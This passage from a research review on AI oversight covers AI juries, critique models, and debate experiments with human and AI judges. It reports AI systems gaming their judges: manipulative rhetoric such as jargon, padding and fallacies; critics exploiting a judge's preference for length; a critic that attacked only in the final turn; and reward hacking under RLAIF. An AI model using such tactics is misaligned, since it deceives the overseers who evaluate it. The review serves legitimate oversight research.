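By this measure, $K$ judges are equivalent to only $K/[1+(K-1)\rho]$ independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of copies of one MiniMax model on a standard test, and 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges would never raise that above 1.43. Juries that combined different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

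*RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of AI juries, shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average of scores by any amount, and proposes a more robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. The robust average does not protect against an error that most of the jury shares.

Voudouris and colleagues leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, what kinds of diversity help, whether members should discuss the case before voting, and whether to combine people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues ran the first experiments on these questions and call their results on juries preliminary. When all the AI judges on a panel used the same model and shared the same mistaken belief, adding more judges did not remove the error. Discussion helped only diverse panels.

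Their debaters defended assigned statements, so the experiments could not test the case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial, in which a debater searches for the claims most likely to fool the jury. Drawing a new jury at random for each debate would stop a debater from studying particular jurors, but it would not help with a question that misleads most people in the jury pool.

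## Experiments with human judges helped by AI

Besides debating, an AI model can help a human judge by pointing out flaws in an answer, looking up evidence or offering its own verdict. Each kind of help can correct a judge's mistakes but can also cause new ones.

### Critiques and fact-checking help

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. In 2024, OpenAI trained critic models to describe bugs in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than paid contractors did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic model caught about as many bugs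 as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The 63% figure comes from human ratings, so people may have preferred some critiques because they sounded thorough.

An imaginary bug can lead a reviewer to reject good code. Following help that is wrong is called over-reliance, and ignoring help that is right is called under-reliance. Suppose an AI assistant answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $q$. A rater follows its advice with probability $s$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong. The rater's accuracy is then

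$$q\,s+(1-q)(1-w)$$

The table gives some examples for an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

| Rater | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always follows the assistant | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| Suspicious | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Discerning | 95% | 50% | 86% |

The trusting rater catches 30% of the assistant's mistakes but also rejects a tenth of its correct advice. Those rejections add more errors than the catches remove, so this rater would be more accurate accepting all the advice without checking it. The suspicious rater catches most of the mistakes but is even less accurate overall. A rater with help is more accurate than the assistant only if the rater can tell the assistant's correct advice from its mistakes well enough.

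In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind compared ways for an AI assistant to help raters check facts in AI-written text. The help improved accuracy, but raters who saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only the search results and evidence it had found trusted it more appropriately. Hiding the verdict can also make raters rely on the assistant too little, since they may misread evidence that it interpreted correctly. When the team used the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its judgments with human ones, the results were better than those of either people or the AI rater alone.

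### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who sees an AI system's answer may come to believe it and then look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues, who also produced *FindTheFlaws*, examined this in two 2025 studies. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, then tested simple ways of helping them check its answers.

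None of the methods gave an overall advantage. In the first study, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but such a benefit can easily disappear from the total. If a model is right 80% of the time, a 10-point gain in people's accuracy on its wrong answers adds 2 points to their overall accuracy, and a 2.5-point loss on its right answers cancels that gain. In the second study, participants researched the questions online and became more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones. Giving people time and a search engine doesn't ensure that they will find an error.

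Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier work that had been more optimistic about simple forms of help. They found that the human evaluators had known things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was a 2022 model, so a similar advantage may have helped people do better than the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether any new procedure beats simply accepting the model's answer, and whether it still does with harder problems and more capable models.

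### Debates about unfamiliar science

Debate experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results, and debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. When Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the passage, debate beat consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for one answer, right or wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models also helped both human and AI judges in this setting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy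 from training models to debate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this follow-up used a calibrated judge because an earlier judge had believed a debater about 90% of the time.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair consisted of the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it had funded exploratory research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn.

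Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate. The researchers told them not to look anything up. In the consultancy condition, participants could question a single copy of the model, which argued for either the true or the false statement. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, 172 of them in the main comparison.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence before and after |
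|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |

After the debate, 19 people had switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4 from right to wrong. Consultancy changed more people's answers, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Consultancy is a risky form of help because it increased people's confidence more than debate did but didn't make them more accurate.

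Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, but from a low starting point. After the debate, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so they were not clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, which left it fewer errors to correct. The change in accuracy was roughly 19 points better with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36 points. That interval is not adjusted for the many comparisons in the study.

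The last row of the table shows whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. For example, someone who read that Concorde had carried passengers might work out that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight. After the debate, 58.4% answered the related question correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because this figure is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question that had been debated. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data can't show that the two groups did equally well.

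### Prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand about each topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people whose general belief was correct, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those whose belief was wrong. Debate seems to have corrected many people who started out wrong, although most of that group still chose the false statement. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

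Salman Rahman and colleagues had asked a similar question in 2025, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to hold stronger views. They divided their judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Debate again worked better than consultancy. The human judges improved less than those of Carro and colleagues, but they were more accurate to begin with.

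The newer study used unfamiliar topics partly because people were likely to have weak beliefs about them, so its results provide little evidence about judges who are strongly committed to a false belief. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing had enabled people to make human organs. Whether it is true depends on whether simple printed tissues count as organs, so the researchers may have classified some well-informed people as mistaken.

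### Voting and discussion

The highest accuracy came from combining several people's judgments. Carro and colleagues assembled 72 groups of three from people who had already read the same debate, then calculated how each group would have voted. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant.

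Most of that increase came from reading the debate rather than from voting. Individuals in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so weighted voting added only about 4 points. If three people each have a 61.3% chance of being right and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 66.7% of the time. Simple majorities in the data were right 62.5% of the time. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it could also be due to people making the same mistakes about a debate.

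Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if more confident people are right more often, and in these experiments they were. Judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. A developer could keep only the high-confidence judgments and send the rest to experts, but at a threshold of 85 the developer would keep only about 28% of all judgments.

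### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

The debaters in that study had not learned from human verdicts which kinds of argument win. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 study of bias-exploiting rhetoric, mentioned in the previous section, used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the full story and could use only facts from it, while the judge saw only the debate.

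The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** tying later arguments to facts that the judge had read at the start.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and supporting detail to make the same case.
- **Jargon:** using legal or forensic terms that added no evidence.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as offering only two explanations when there were others.

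Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability that a person would choose the first speaker:

$$P(\text{first speaker})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta X)$$

Here $X$ is 1 if the first speaker used the rhetoric, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. The constant $\alpha$ sets the first speaker's overall advantage, $\beta$ measures the effect of the rhetoric, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier. The average shift towards the side that used the rhetoric is

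$$\Delta=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)\big]$$

The fitted values $\alpha=0.448$ and $\beta=0.366$ give a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Who used the rhetoric | People | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with plain debates, rhetoric gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker none, possibly because the first speaker was already winning most of the plain debates and had less to gain. The plain condition also had only 72 judges, so its exact figure is uncertain.

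No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the study was too small to tell them apart. The researchers also selected the rewritten debates for persuasiveness, keeping each one only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of typical jargon or extra length. But the selection makes the test more relevant to oversight, because training on a judge's verdicts would also favour whatever persuades the judge. A debater trained on people's verdicts might find techniques that work better on people than these did.

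The researchers added the rhetoric without changing the opponent's speeches, so the opponent never pointed out the faulty reasoning or the empty jargon. Such rebuttals are the main defence that debate is supposed to provide, and a live opponent might have reduced the effect.

Judges found it hard to protect themselves from manipulative rhetoric. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side that used it. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were no better at naming the true culprit. The rhetoric supported the truth about as often as a falsehood, so distrusting it led judges away from right answers as well as wrong ones. Warning judges to look for bias might not help much either, because 49% of those who read a plain debate reported bias, compared with 55% of those who read a manipulated one.

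Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to choose the side with the rhetoric. Weighted voting, which did best in the experiments on unfamiliar science, would probably not have helped here.

Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this 22-point difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain some of the gap.

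### Why the two results are compatible

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared plain debates with manipulated ones, without asking judges for a verdict beforehand. Their study therefore shows that rhetoric can change who wins, but it can't show whether debate helps. Debate could improve people's initial answers and still reward manipulation.

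The tasks also gave judges different opportunities to learn. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side could mention that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, which many people may not have known and which is strong evidence against the other side. In the mysteries, both sides selected facts from the same story, and the evidence allowed competing interpretations. Even in the plain debates, judges named the culprit only 51% of the time. Style may have influenced judges more in the mysteries because the evidence gave them little basis for choosing a side.

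Suppose judges are right 57.6% of the time after a plain debate, and rhetoric always moves verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that uses it. If only the false side used rhetoric, accuracy would fall to 49.0%, and most of the benefit that Carro and colleagues found would disappear. If only the true side used it, accuracy would rise to 66.2%. The two figures come from different tasks, so this only illustrates that an effect of this size could matter and that its direction depends on which side uses rhetoric better.

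In training, both sides would learn whatever techniques win. If these techniques help true and false claims equally, their effects might roughly cancel out, but if they help false claims more, training would make verdicts less reliable. Liu and colleagues gave the rhetoric to only one side at a time, so their experiment does not show which would happen.

Participants who explained their verdict mainly by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the difference may also have arisen because some debates contained clearer physical evidence and were therefore easier to judge.

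### When the judge is a model

Developers may also use weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and recorded the models' accuracy before and after the debates.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
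| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did no better than guessing after a debate, so a debate can also lead a weak judge to change correct answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then instructed models to adopt a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but not the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when given the true belief and less accurate when given the false one. A model told to hold a belief may only be acting as if it does, so these results are weaker evidence about belief than the results from human judges.

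Panels of AI judges did not reliably do better. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion that had to end in agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss occurred in panels that had started with a correct majority. Discussion without forced agreement raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels varied both the models and their invented personalities, so either could explain the gain.

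*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which the strong model defended its answer without a critic. They trained no models on the verdicts. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises correct and incorrect answers. They also checked how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the answer themselves.

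| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked answer: consultancy | Judge checked answer: debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
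| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising right and wrong answers, and the judge still checked the answer for itself. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage, and the judges often summarised its comments instead of testing them. With five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability. The wording of the instructions also affected the gain. A simpler prompt reduced the first pairing's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

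Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false-positive rate (how often the judge accepted wrong answers) by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, since accepted wrong answers did the most damage in the experiments with faulty verifiers. A single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, as later rounds of argument added almost nothing. On programming problems, adding a second consultant who defended the same kind of answer did not produce the same gain, which suggests that the criticism mattered more than the extra computation.

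### Debate as a training signal

Experiments without training can't show whether debaters will learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this at Google DeepMind using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdict replaces the human rating. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

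In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

Under ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising even after the solutions started becoming less accurate, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

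The 2-point gain at the peak is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could explain part of the delay in exploitation, though it less obviously explains the higher peak.

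In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers then penalised critiques above a set limit, and limits of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation. However, a critic with a valid but complicated objection may not have room to explain it. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for that.

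*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiment with a 2026 one by Wells and colleagues, who had less success in protecting the judge. They trained a Qwen3 model to solve easier mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with language models as judges. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional terms. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

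The solver's accuracy improved anyway. A judge can be too harsh and still give a useful reward if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Most right answers then get no reward, but they are still rewarded more often than wrong ones, and $J$, the measure from Gupta and Joshi's review, is 0.15. These verdicts could still train a better solver, but they would be nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

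The DeepMind researchers suggest that the tasks explain some of the difference. The Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of its problems, which the researchers think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The DeepMind model still had much room to improve at both solving and criticising. Neither experiment used a human judge, so neither shows which ways of pressuring people a trained critic would find.

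Researchers can look for such problems with fewer resources by having each debater write several arguments and keeping the one the judge likes best. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing from ten candidates raised accuracy by 20–40%, and that selection could also produce arguments that exploit the judge in some cases. This method can reveal only strategies that the model already uses occasionally, whereas training can gradually create new ones.

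In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran experiments on the prover–estimator procedure described in the previous section. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. The theory describes what debaters would do at equilibrium, when neither could gain by changing strategy, but ordinary training did not reliably lead the agents to the useful equilibria.
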